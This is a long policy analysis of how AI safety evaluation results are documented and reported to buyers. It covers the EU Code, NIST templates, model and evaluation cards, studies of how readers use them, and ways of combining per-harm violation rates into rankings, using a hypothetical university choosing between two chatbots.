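The report must include all test results relevant to these risks. For each test, the provider explains how it ran and scored the test, and compares the scores with those of other versions of the model and, where possible, of people. It also supplies at least five randomly chosen pairs of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. This goes further than MLCommons' grade report, which has no individual answers, but five is very few. B failed 8% of the weapons prompts, so five random answers to them would include a violation only about a third of the time.

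After reporting the evidence, the provider must justify releasing the model. It must already have written a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and states which tiers are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write one. The provider compares the model with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. In the report, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how it reached its decision. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators or explains why there were none.

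This report is the most detailed of these documents, but it helps the regulator much more than the buyer. The university would not receive it, because the Code asks providers to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### A NIST template for the same model

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains the template known as AI 300-1, which is for public documents. It is a voluntary first draft that NIST hopes will become an international standard. The template for models has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is required, so a supplier could name B's model precisely, publish no test results and still claim that its document conformed.

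The draft also has a more detailed "default profile". If B's supplier followed it, the evaluation part would look something like this:

| Field | Status | What B's supplier could write |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Recommended | 4,000 prompts in four harm categories, marked by an AI judge |
| Metrics and results | Recommended | Safe rate of 97.5% |
| Total and separate results | Optional | Violation rates of 0.5% for hate speech and self-harm, 1% for specialised advice and 8% for weapons |
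| Reliability of the results | Optional | A 95% interval for each rate |
| Limitations | Recommended if tests revealed limits that users might not expect | Much weaker on weapons than on other harms |
| Risk analysis | Recommended if this model or a similar one has already caused publicly documented harm | How someone could misuse the answers about weapons, and what risk remains |

The total would appear in a recommended field and the category results in an optional one. The draft suggests splitting the recommended results by task, but a task such as tutoring can involve several kinds of harm. The limitations field is a better safeguard, since an 8% failure rate on weapons probably counts as a limit that users might not expect. But the supplier decides whether it counts, and even if it does, the field is only recommended.

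Amironesei and Dunietz would also limit the document to the model, excluding filters and other software around it, because they consider methods for documenting whole systems less mature.

Buyers could fix much of this themselves. The draft lets anyone write a profile that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory, but a profile can't relax the template's requirements. The university could write one requiring violation rates and intervals for each harm category. A profile from the US government would have more effect, because federal agencies already have to obtain a model, system or data card when they buy language models.

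### Evaluation Cards and the state of public reporting

Even a well-designed template is useful only if developers fill it in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Evaluation Cards* by collecting results that were already public. Their system combines test results, descriptions of benchmarks and information about models. They based its design on 52 papers and on interviews with technical and policy staff (they give the number as both 10 and 12).

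An ordinary leaderboard lists a model, a benchmark and a score. Evaluation Cards place each score in a five-level hierarchy. The table shows the paper's example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on a mathematics test, next to an invented path for a safety result.

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's score | A safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH | Refusal tests |
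| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis | HELM Safety |
| Benchmark | One set of test items with a scoring method | MATH-500 | HarmBench |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | Copyrighted text |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Judges' average rating |

In a hierarchy of scores, a reader can trace a total to the results behind it. If a developer advertised a high score on HELM Safety, the university could check whether HarmBench was a weak point. This works only if someone has published the lower-level results, because they can't be recovered from the total alone.

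#### One record, two views

Each card covers four things: whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It has a research view, which lists the missing settings and the differences between test set-ups, and a summary view, which appears first and is for regulators and other readers without technical training. The summary view replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience.

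Both views draw on the same record, so a policy adviser and a researcher can discuss the same result at different levels of detail. AILuminate also gives experts and non-experts different information, but its simple version is a grade, while the cards' simple version is a set of plain statements. Policy staff had told Reuel and colleagues that they needed clear takeaways because they had little time. Early reactions were favourable, but the team found its interviewees through its own networks and has yet to test systematically how well people use the cards.

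#### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the unique combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the result. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Both can affect a safety score. A short limit, for example, could cut off an answer before it reached the harmful part.

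Some of the missing settings may be in a paper or log that the system did not collect, so the 96.5% figure could overstate how much developers and testers leave unpublished. But it probably understates how many results are hard to repeat, because a tester may also need the exact prompts, the judge and the filters. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside testers.

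The median documentation score may not fairly measure how well developers documented their benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system checks for, or 3 of 28 fields. But the system takes most of this information from automatically generated descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks have a generated description.

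Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so a buyer usually can't check a score against anyone else's. The developer was the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on tests of AI agents. That is reassuring about public safety benchmarks, but less so about the tests in system cards, which developers often design and run themselves and outsiders may be unable to repeat.

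Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. This count is an unreliable estimate of how often testers disagree, partly because the threshold doesn't account for chance. The system may also have matched the wrong results. For example, it lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one benchmark, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two testers may have tested different ones.

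### Deciding from separate results

Even when a rule requires separate results, the reader still has to decide how to choose between A and B. Suppose three members of the university's staff see the violation rates for all four harm categories. One prefers B because it does better in three of the four. Another compares the systems' worst categories and prefers A, whose violation rate is never above 3%. The third prefers B because it has 100 violations in total and A has 120, but the separate results were supposed to replace that total.

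Each of them used a summary rule without having to state it. Someone who already preferred one supplier could choose the rule that favoured it, perhaps without noticing. This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, because a published total at least lets other people see and criticise its weights.

Some of the guidance leaves this problem out on purpose. The AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union belong to a network for AI measurement, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's first best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results and tests of refusals. Reuel and colleagues also decline to judge whether a score is good enough, because the answer depends on the use and the law. They assign no grades or pass marks because they want to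 make reporting choices visible rather than enforce a standard. Their system does calculate a completeness score from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that developers could present a high one as evidence of a good test.

In its risk framework, NIST accepts that measurements can reveal a trade-off without settling it, and asks organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and give their reasons. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has organisations build their tests around their own objectives, which should at least make them think about what matters before they see the results. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers and suggest separate versions for different audiences. This makes the results easier to read but doesn't help readers weigh them. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to acknowledge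 readers without technical training who use test results, for example to write insurance.

NIST, which publishes much of this guidance, has also combined several kinds of data into an index called CoRIx, as part of its pilot programme for testing AI in realistic settings. It lists the weighting of the indicators and the treatment of uncertainty as future work, so it has not yet settled how to combine results.

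ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code go furthest, because both require a decision rule. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk and compare its risks with them. The Code requires this for each systemic risk, and the provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The provider must also judge the overall systemic risk, and must work out for itself how to combine the separate risks.

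Both rules guide the organisation managing the risk. If the university adopted ISO/IEC 42001, it would still have to write its own criteria. The Code's tiers would not help the university much, because they concern large-scale harm to society. A model could pass all of them and still give dangerous answers to a student thinking about self-harm.

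## How people read model cards, fact sheets and scorecards

Separate results help the university only if its staff read and understand them. Most studies of how people read AI documentation report what readers say they want or find clear. A few gave readers a task and measured how well they did it. There are stronger experiments on hospital reports and food labels.

### What vendors write in the GovAI FactSheet

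The evidence closest to real purchasing comes from American state and local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies that is separate from the research organisation GovAI, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

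Two of the researchers marked each sheet from 1 to 3 on four subjects. Vendors did best at describing what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning the top mark. Twenty-two sheets earned the lowest mark on evaluation, and the same number did on training data. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though most of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number with little supporting detail, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies had little basis for comparing products.

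Some vendors answered the question about performance with marketing figures. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer may well care about the time saved, but this figure doesn't show how often the reports contain mistakes.

AI specialists assigned the marks based on what they thought an official would need, using a rubric designed for other documents. The count of sheets without results depends much less on judgement.

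### What agencies did with the sheets

Agency staff looked for different information in the same document. One always asked about training data, out of concern for women and people of colour. A finance specialist wanted to know only whether the product solved the problem, and said, "I don't care about the programming".

When a sheet didn't give agencies enough information to make a judgement, they often relied on outside certificates, such as ISO certification or a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's data and security controls. These certificates cover an organisation's processes, and Kuehnert and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for bias or for a model's behaviour.

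The sheets worked better for starting conversations. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask what the reviewers look for. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheets this way and advise the Coalition not to award a quality certificate based on the sheets alone.

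These findings are based on interviewees' accounts of their own work. The researchers recruited people who were already active in the Coalition and worked with its leaders, so other agencies may read the sheets less carefully or not at all. The study also didn't follow any contract from sheet to award, so it can't show whether a sheet ever changed a purchase.

### Why vendors leave results out

The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, which vendors use to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. But the registry also makes vendors cautious, because competitors can read the sheets. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the laws that let anyone request government records. Other vendors could not answer some questions because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it.

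If system B's supplier completed such a sheet, it would have good reason to print the safe rate of 97.5% and leave out the 8% violation rate on weapons. Rivals could quote the 8% in their sales pitches without publishing a figure of their own. Voluntary public disclosure therefore probably encourages suppliers to publish totals rather than results by category. Kuehnert and colleagues did not test this, but the vendors' worries about competitors suggest it. A duty that binds every supplier, like the one in GSA's contract clause to report weakened guardrails, puts candid suppliers at less of a disadvantage.

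Model cards often leave out limitations and evaluation results. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Of those cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% covered evaluation. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues found that both open-source and commercial developers rarely explained their evaluation results or gave concrete ethical measurements.

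These figures are old, and a hobbyist who shares a free model has less reason to document it than a company with customers does. But the FactSheet study found much the same pattern in 2025 among companies trying to sell to governments.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects how many people use a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%.

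Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. Even so, one positive result out of two is weak evidence. Downloads at least record what people did, but they don't show whether people chose well, since a good card could attract users to a model that doesn't suit them.

### A short card against a long report

The best experiment on AI documents, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared a short card with a long report. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each read a card about one of two imaginary supermarket systems and a report about the other. One system let customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the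 researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

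All three groups wrote better emails with the card and took between 17% and 25% less time. The two expert groups improved more than the public did, yet fewer of them preferred the card, so asking people which format they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them.

The experiment measured how well people argued, not whether they decided correctly. Participants could recommend or reject a system, and a persuasive email in favour of a dangerous one could have earned a 5. The ratings may also have favoured the card. Raters looked for risks and ways to reduce them, which the card printed side by side, so readers could easily copy them into an email. The raters had also helped develop the card, although they did not know who had used it.

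Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. One developer found it "a little simple" and suspected something was missing from the big picture. A compliance expert preferred the report because it was detailed enough for a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues agree that a card can't replace a full report when someone has to prove compliance. Their card has a code that links to the report, but they did not test whether readers would follow it.

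The card shows the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act, followed by separate entries for benefits, risks, data and the accuracy of each model. The experiment therefore supports cutting and arranging information, but it does not show that merging the results into one number would help.

### What analysts missed in a standard model card

Readers can misunderstand what a model does even after reading a detailed card. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts, none of whom had a degree-level background in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The analysts read a standard card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, and almost half could not say correctly what the model did. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

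The analysts then tried an interactive card, which let them test their own sentences and see how the model performed on different groups of examples. Eighteen found it easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. They were giving opinions on a prototype that its designers had just demonstrated. They had all seen the standard card first, so they had already spent time working out what the model was for.

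The standard card was hard to use because its information was spread over two pages for two related models. Much of the improvement also had little to do with interaction. The new card had a short summary at the top, plainer language and warnings about small samples, which a printed card could also include.

Warnings about small samples matter for anyone reading a profile. In an earlier round of interviews with ten specialists, one judged that the model did well on a group of examples, then took the judgement back after noticing how few examples there were. A university employee could likewise trust a low violation rate for self-harm that came from only 20 prompts.

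Time was another obstacle. One analyst would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" of hunting for information. But several analysts were wary of relying on too little information. One distrusted any card that reported a single metric, suspecting that the developer had picked the one that looked good. Another warned that using a card as the only source of evidence would quickly get someone fired. Two others, though, worried that more detailed safety guidance could create a false sense of security.

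### An A for the less accurate model

A grade is quick to read, but readers can easily misjudge what went into it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, a study presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues showed 16 practitioners two labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. Each label had an overall grade for an image-recognition model and four coloured icons with the underlying measurements.

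| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Images identified correctly | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to altered images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per use | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Running time | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

The A-rated model gets 37% of images wrong, almost twice the error rate of the C-rated model. It earns the better grade because it is faster and uses less energy. The A-rated model may be the right choice for a small device, but a hospital sorting scans would surely want the C-rated one. Like an average safety score, the grade lets good results on some measures make up for bad results on others.

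The interviewees liked the labels, and several said these would speed up decisions. Yet some noticed the colours on the icons only when the second label appeared, and one asked what green meant. Another took "robustness" to mean that a model seldom hallucinates, or makes things up, which is a problem with chatbots, not image classifiers. In a preprint of the study, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) counted 20 passages showing confusion about how the overall grade was formed, 18 about robustness, 15 about accuracy, and 14 about the colours and relative scoring. Several of these passages could come from the same interviewee.

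One software developer praised the label for helping him "to decide immediately", though he had asked earlier in the interview what weights determined the grade. He was apparently willing to act on a grade he could not yet explain. A startup founder said that once people knew the labels, they would no longer have to read the sources, although he also wanted to test models himself.

The labels also changed what people talked about. Hardly anyone had mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but they discussed it at length once they saw the labels. A safety label would probably have a similar effect, so if it listed hate speech but not weapons, buyers might well stop asking about weapons.

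The interviews are more useful for finding misunderstandings than for estimating how common they are. Fischer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, five of the 16 participants had worked with at least one of the researchers, and no participant had to choose a product. Some of the researchers had also invented the labels, which makes the reported confusion more credible than the praise.

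### Experiments on hospitals, nursing homes and food

Researchers in other fields have tested how displays affect choices, sometimes with real purchases. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on how people compare hospitals. Readers who saw only the most relevant quality information understood it better and made better choices than readers who also saw less important facts. People also found a staffing figure easier to understand when a higher number meant better care (nurses per 100 patients) than when a lower number did (patients per nurse).

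In these experiments, the researchers showed people less by removing facts that mattered little, not by combining the quality measures into one score. The results suggest that the university's staff would cope better with four violation rates than with a 200-page system card. They also suggest that a table should not mix results where high is good with results where high is bad. Microsoft's catalogue mixes the two in its tests of hate-speech recognition and dangerous knowledge.

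Food researchers have compared a single grade with separate results more directly. Nutri-Score gives a product one letter from A to E, while traffic-light labels show separate colours for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank products by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five types of label. Nutri-Score improved the rankings most, followed by the traffic lights.

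This is good evidence that a summary helps people judge what it summarises. But the test was about overall nutritional quality, and a person who needs to avoid salt can get that information only from the traffic lights. The research team also included people who had developed Nutri-Score. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found too little evidence that Nutri-Score works.

In a trial in French supermarkets, the effects of front-of-pack nutrition labels were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, in which researchers put 1.9 million labels of four kinds on products in 60 shops. Nutri-Score again did best, but it improved the overall nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by only 2.5%.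 It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% and had no effect on purchases of the rest.

Summary ratings can also strongly affect people's choices. The American government had published detailed measures of nursing homes for about six years before it added an overall rating of one to five stars in December 2008. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, found that one-star homes then typically lost about 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. Families evidently responded to the stars in a way they hadn't to the details. It is less certain whether they found better care, partly because homes reported some of the underlying data themselves.

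### Unread detail and overtrusted summaries

The evidence suggests that safety results are hard to publish clearly. Many buyers will never see system B's 8% violation rate on weapons if the supplier puts it deep in a long card. But if the supplier prints only the 97.5%, buyers will see it and may believe it covers far more than the test did.

The evidence that people miss or misread detail is strong, because it includes failed comprehension tests and changes in demand as well as complaints. The evidence that they read too much into summaries is weaker, at least for AI, and the clearest experiment concerns food packaging. Roe, Levy and Derby (1999), in *The Impact of Health Claims on Consumer Search and Product Evaluation Outcomes*, found that a health claim on the front of a package made shoppers less likely to look at the details on the back and led them to rate the product as healthier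 in ways the claim did not mention. But a claim such as "low in fat" is advertising about one attribute, and readers may treat an independent grade differently.

Short summaries don't always make people more trusting. Bogucka and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Fischer and colleagues describe two experiments on seals that vouch for an AI system's trustworthiness. One found that the seals increased trust, and the other found no effect.

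Most of these studies don't compare a single number with anything, although people often treat the choice as one between a single number and a long document. Bogucka and colleagues compared a short set of separate entries with a long report, and Peters and colleagues compared fewer measures with more. Their results support using a short set of separate entries at least as much as they support using a single number. Only the food studies compared a single grade with a few separate results, and the grade did better on the question it was designed to answer.

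### How far buyers resemble shoppers and patients

Procurement staff are more likely than shoppers to read the detail, because their employers pay them to compare products, they can question the supplier, and they usually have to justify their choice. A team can also divide the work, so that a security specialist reads the results on weapons while a student counsellor reads those on self-harm.

Many professional buyers have no more technical training than a shopper has in nutrition. Participants in the FactSheet study acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed disclosures. Simpler displays seem to help experts too, since developers and compliance experts gained at least as much from the impact card as the public did. This is the best reason to think the findings on patients also apply to professional buyers.

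A university buying a chatbot for its students is probably more like a family choosing a nursing home than a shopper choosing breakfast cereal. Universities and families are making a rare and expensive decision, often on behalf of someone else, that they can't easily reverse. Shoppers buy the same foods every week and can learn from their mistakes.

A misleading score could have a larger effect in a tender than in a supermarket. A shopper can ignore a Nutri-Score, but an official who has published a formula with 20 points for safety has to apply it, even if they don't believe the score.

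### The missing experiment on AI buyers

None of these studies gave people who buy AI different displays of the same safety results and checked whether they chose the right product. Systems A and B would make a good test because the total favours B, which is the right choice for a buyer worried about self-harm but the wrong one for a buyer worried about weapons. An experiment needs both cases, because one that used only misleading totals would be biased against totals.

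Researchers could randomly assign buyers to one of four displays: the total alone, the four category results alone, both together, or a long system card with everything in it. Each buyer would work through both cases, with different product names. The researchers would record the buyer's choice, the time it took and which results the buyer looked at. They should also ask what the buyer believes about untested behavior, such as how the product behaves in long conversations. The answers would show whether people infer more about untested behavior from a total than from category results.

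Comparing the total alone with the total plus the category results would be especially useful, because publishing both works as a compromise only if buyers look past the total. If most buyers still chose B when weapons mattered most, the category results would not have helped them.

Such an experiment would be affordable. With about 150 buyers per display, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60% to 75%. They would need about 600 buyers in total, or about one from each member of the GovAI Coalition. But imaginary purchases have no consequences, and the supermarket trial showed how much an effect can shrink in real life. So a few agencies would also have to test the displays in actual tenders, showing different reviewers the same bids in different formats.

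## Summary rules that stop one harm offsetting another

Several rules other than averaging also turn separate results into one score, verdict or ranking, but are designed to limit how far a good result in one harm category can offset a bad one in another. The table applies them to the university's 4,000-prompt test, in which system A had a safe rate of 97% in every category, while system B had at least 99% in three categories and 92% on weapons.

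| Rule | System A | System B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safe rate | 97.0% | 97.5% | B |
| Worst category | 97.0% | 92.0% | A |
| Floor of 95% in every category | Pass | Fail | A |
| Geometric mean of safe rates | 97.0% | 97.4% | B |
| Geometric mean of violation rates (lower is better) | 3.0% | 1.2% | B |
| At least as good in every category | No | No | Neither |

### Worst categories and floors

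The worst-category rule scores each system by its lowest category safe rate, so better results in one category cannot offset worse results in another. B's supplier could raise B's score above 92% only by reducing weapons violations.

But the rule also leaves out every category except the one with the lowest safe rate. A product with a safe rate of 96.9% on weapons and 100% on everything else would rank below A, although most buyers would prefer it. The rule also does not account for severity, because the category with the most violations may not be the one where violations do the most damage. A system that failed 6% of hate speech prompts would rank below one that failed 5% of weapons prompts.

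A floor gives a pass or a fail instead of a score, and the result depends heavily on where the floor is set. At 90% both systems pass, at 95% only A does, and at 98% neither does. The university can also set a different floor for each category. Both systems would fail if it required 99% for weapons and 95% for hate speech, for example. Separate floors account for severity without requiring anyone to decide how many hateful remarks are as bad as one weapons violation. SSVC, the decision tree for software flaws, also avoids this kind of conversion between harms.

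Some AI testers already work this way. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a test of medical answers, scores each answer on seven kinds of harm and classifies it as critical if any score reaches 0.4. It calculates a weighted composite only for the other answers, and the composite never changes the classification. A buyer could do the same by rejecting every product that falls below any minimum safety score and then ranking the rest by their averages.

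### Why a geometric mean fails here

People who object to compensation often recommend a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them:

Geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

The geometric mean penalises uneven results. Scores of 90 and 10 average 50, but their geometric mean is only 30. Using the geometric mean lowers B's score only slightly, though, from 97.5% to a little under 97.45%, so B still leads.

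The penalty is small because a geometric mean responds to the ratios between the parts, and B's safe rate on weapons is only about 8% lower than its best one. When the parts are this close together, a simple approximation works well:

Geometric mean ≈ average − variance ÷ (2 × average)

B's four safe rates have a variance of about 10, and 10 ÷ 195 is about 0.05. B would stay ahead of A until its violation rate on weapons reached 9.7%, compared with 10% under a plain average.

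Using violation rates makes the ratios much larger, since 8% is 16 times 0.5%, but it also makes the geometric mean reward uneven results instead of penalizing them. A geometric mean gives small values more influence than an average does, and small violation rates are the good ones. B's result therefore improves from an average of 2.5% to a geometric mean of 1.2%, while A's stays at 3%. If B had no hate speech violations, its geometric mean would be 0%, even if it failed every weapons prompt.

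#### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index combines health, education and income. In 2010 its publisher, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), replaced the plain average with a geometric mean. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) as a move to "imperfect substitutability", meaning that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement in it counts.

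The parts of this index vary far more than safe rates do. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the example of Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, whereas a plain average would be 0.525. Benin's uneven results lower its score by almost 2%, compared with about 0.05% for system B. Even for the index, the switch to a geometric mean had a modest effect. Rodríguez calculated that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's score from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world figure.

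The parts vary so much partly because UNDP rescales them first. A life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and one of 85 years as 1. A safety tester could do the same with safe rates. If 90% counted as 0 and 100% as 1, A would lead by 0.70 to 0.63, but if 80% counted as 0, B would lead by 0.86 to 0.85. The order changes when the zero is set at roughly 85%. UNDP can defend its zero for health, because no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20. A tester has no similar basis for choosing the zero for a safe rate on weapons, and might as well set a floor instead, which is easier to understand.

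Economists have also criticised the geometric mean. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, warned that most users would not realise how much the new formula had reduced the weight on long life in poor countries. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe's income score in 2010 was so close to zero that the country would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. Anand recommends returning to the plain average, which values an extra year of life equally everywhere. That argument is good when the parts are benefits to people, but it is less persuasive for a safety test, where a buyer may have good reason to refuse any trade-off between harms.

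### Ranking only when one system is at least as good throughout

A more cautious rule ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. This rule, which decision theorists call dominance, needs no weights, as in the earlier comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 5 on the API. But it can't rank A and B, because A is better on weapons and B is better on everything else.

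Dominance becomes rarer as the number of categories grows. If two systems were equally likely to win each category and the results were unrelated, one of them would win all four categories in 1 of 8 comparisons, and all twelve AILuminate categories in 1 of 2,048. In practice, a system that does well on one harm tends to do well on others, so dominance is more useful than these figures suggest.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scores nine AI companies from 0 to 100 on each of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, one company is ahead on all four risks, and Anthropic is ahead of every other company on all four. The five undecided pairs are all companies near each other in the overall ranking, where a buyer most needs help. For example, xAI scores 59.6 overall and Z.ai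 59.3, but xAI is ahead on weapons and cyberattacks, and Z.ai on loss of control and manipulation. The worst-category rule would reverse their order, because xAI's lowest score is 41.4 and Z.ai's is 48.1.

### Varying the weights

When neither system dominates, the university can use sensitivity analysis to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. To do this, it chooses a range of weights that reasonable people might defend, recalculates the scores across that range, and reports how often the order changes. The economist Meghnad Desai urged sensitivity analysis for the Human Development Index in 1991, in a passage that Anand quotes.

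A's score is 97.0% under any weights, because it has the same safe rate in every category. B's depends mainly on the weight for weapons. If that weight is W and the other three categories share the rest equally, then:

B's violation rate = 8W + 0.67(1 − W), in per cent

This exceeds A's 3% once W is above about 32%; the university's test used 25%. Dividing the rest unequally makes little difference, because the threshold always lies between 28.6% and 33.3%.

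If the university's staff considered any weight from 20% to 60% defensible, A would lead over about 70% of the range. If they chose 10% to 40%, A would lead over only 27% of it. The share depends on who picks the range, so a tester should also publish the tipping point, which readers can compare with the weight they would choose. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't prevent compensation, because the score is still an average at every point in the range.

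The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues lets readers do some of this themselves. A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts against its safety score, and moving it can change the order of the models considerably. Another control replaces the average with a "worst case", which averages the lowest score each test item received across several rewordings and simulated settings. This lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. In a small survey, 15 of 21 users agreed that the dashboard encouraged them to check other settings, but users were less confident about how the weights affected the ranking.

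### Car safety stars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars, has used minimum scores to award its stars. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores each car out of 100 in four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. To earn a given number of stars, a car must reach the minimum for that number in every stage, a rule Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle". The minimums for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance are lower at first, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

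| Stars | Full minimum in each stage | Safe Driving, 2026 | Safe Driving, 2027 | Crash Avoidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Euro NCAP adds a second kind of floor inside Crash Protection. A car that otherwise qualifies for five stars gets at most four if any body region, such as the driver's chest, scores red in the tests. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average of the four stages, with half the weight on Crash Protection, but uses it only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year.

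The protocol also allows a little compensation. Within the first three stages, a car can move up to 5 surplus points to a neighbouring stage to reach a higher star level. Euro NCAP introduced this mainly to make the rating more stable, since a car could otherwise lose a star over a single point. It adds that technologies in neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes, an argument few people would make for hate speech and weapons.

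#### How a weak result can still earn five stars

The BMW iX3 earned five stars in 2026, with a score of 86% in the Crash Protection stage. Within that stage, it scored only 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and 17% for protecting their pelvis. When Autotouring (2026), a Luxembourg motoring magazine, asked how this was possible, Euro NCAP replied that other results within the stage had made up for the low one. The red-region rule didn't prevent this, presumably because for pedestrians and cyclists it applies only when every test point in the region is red.

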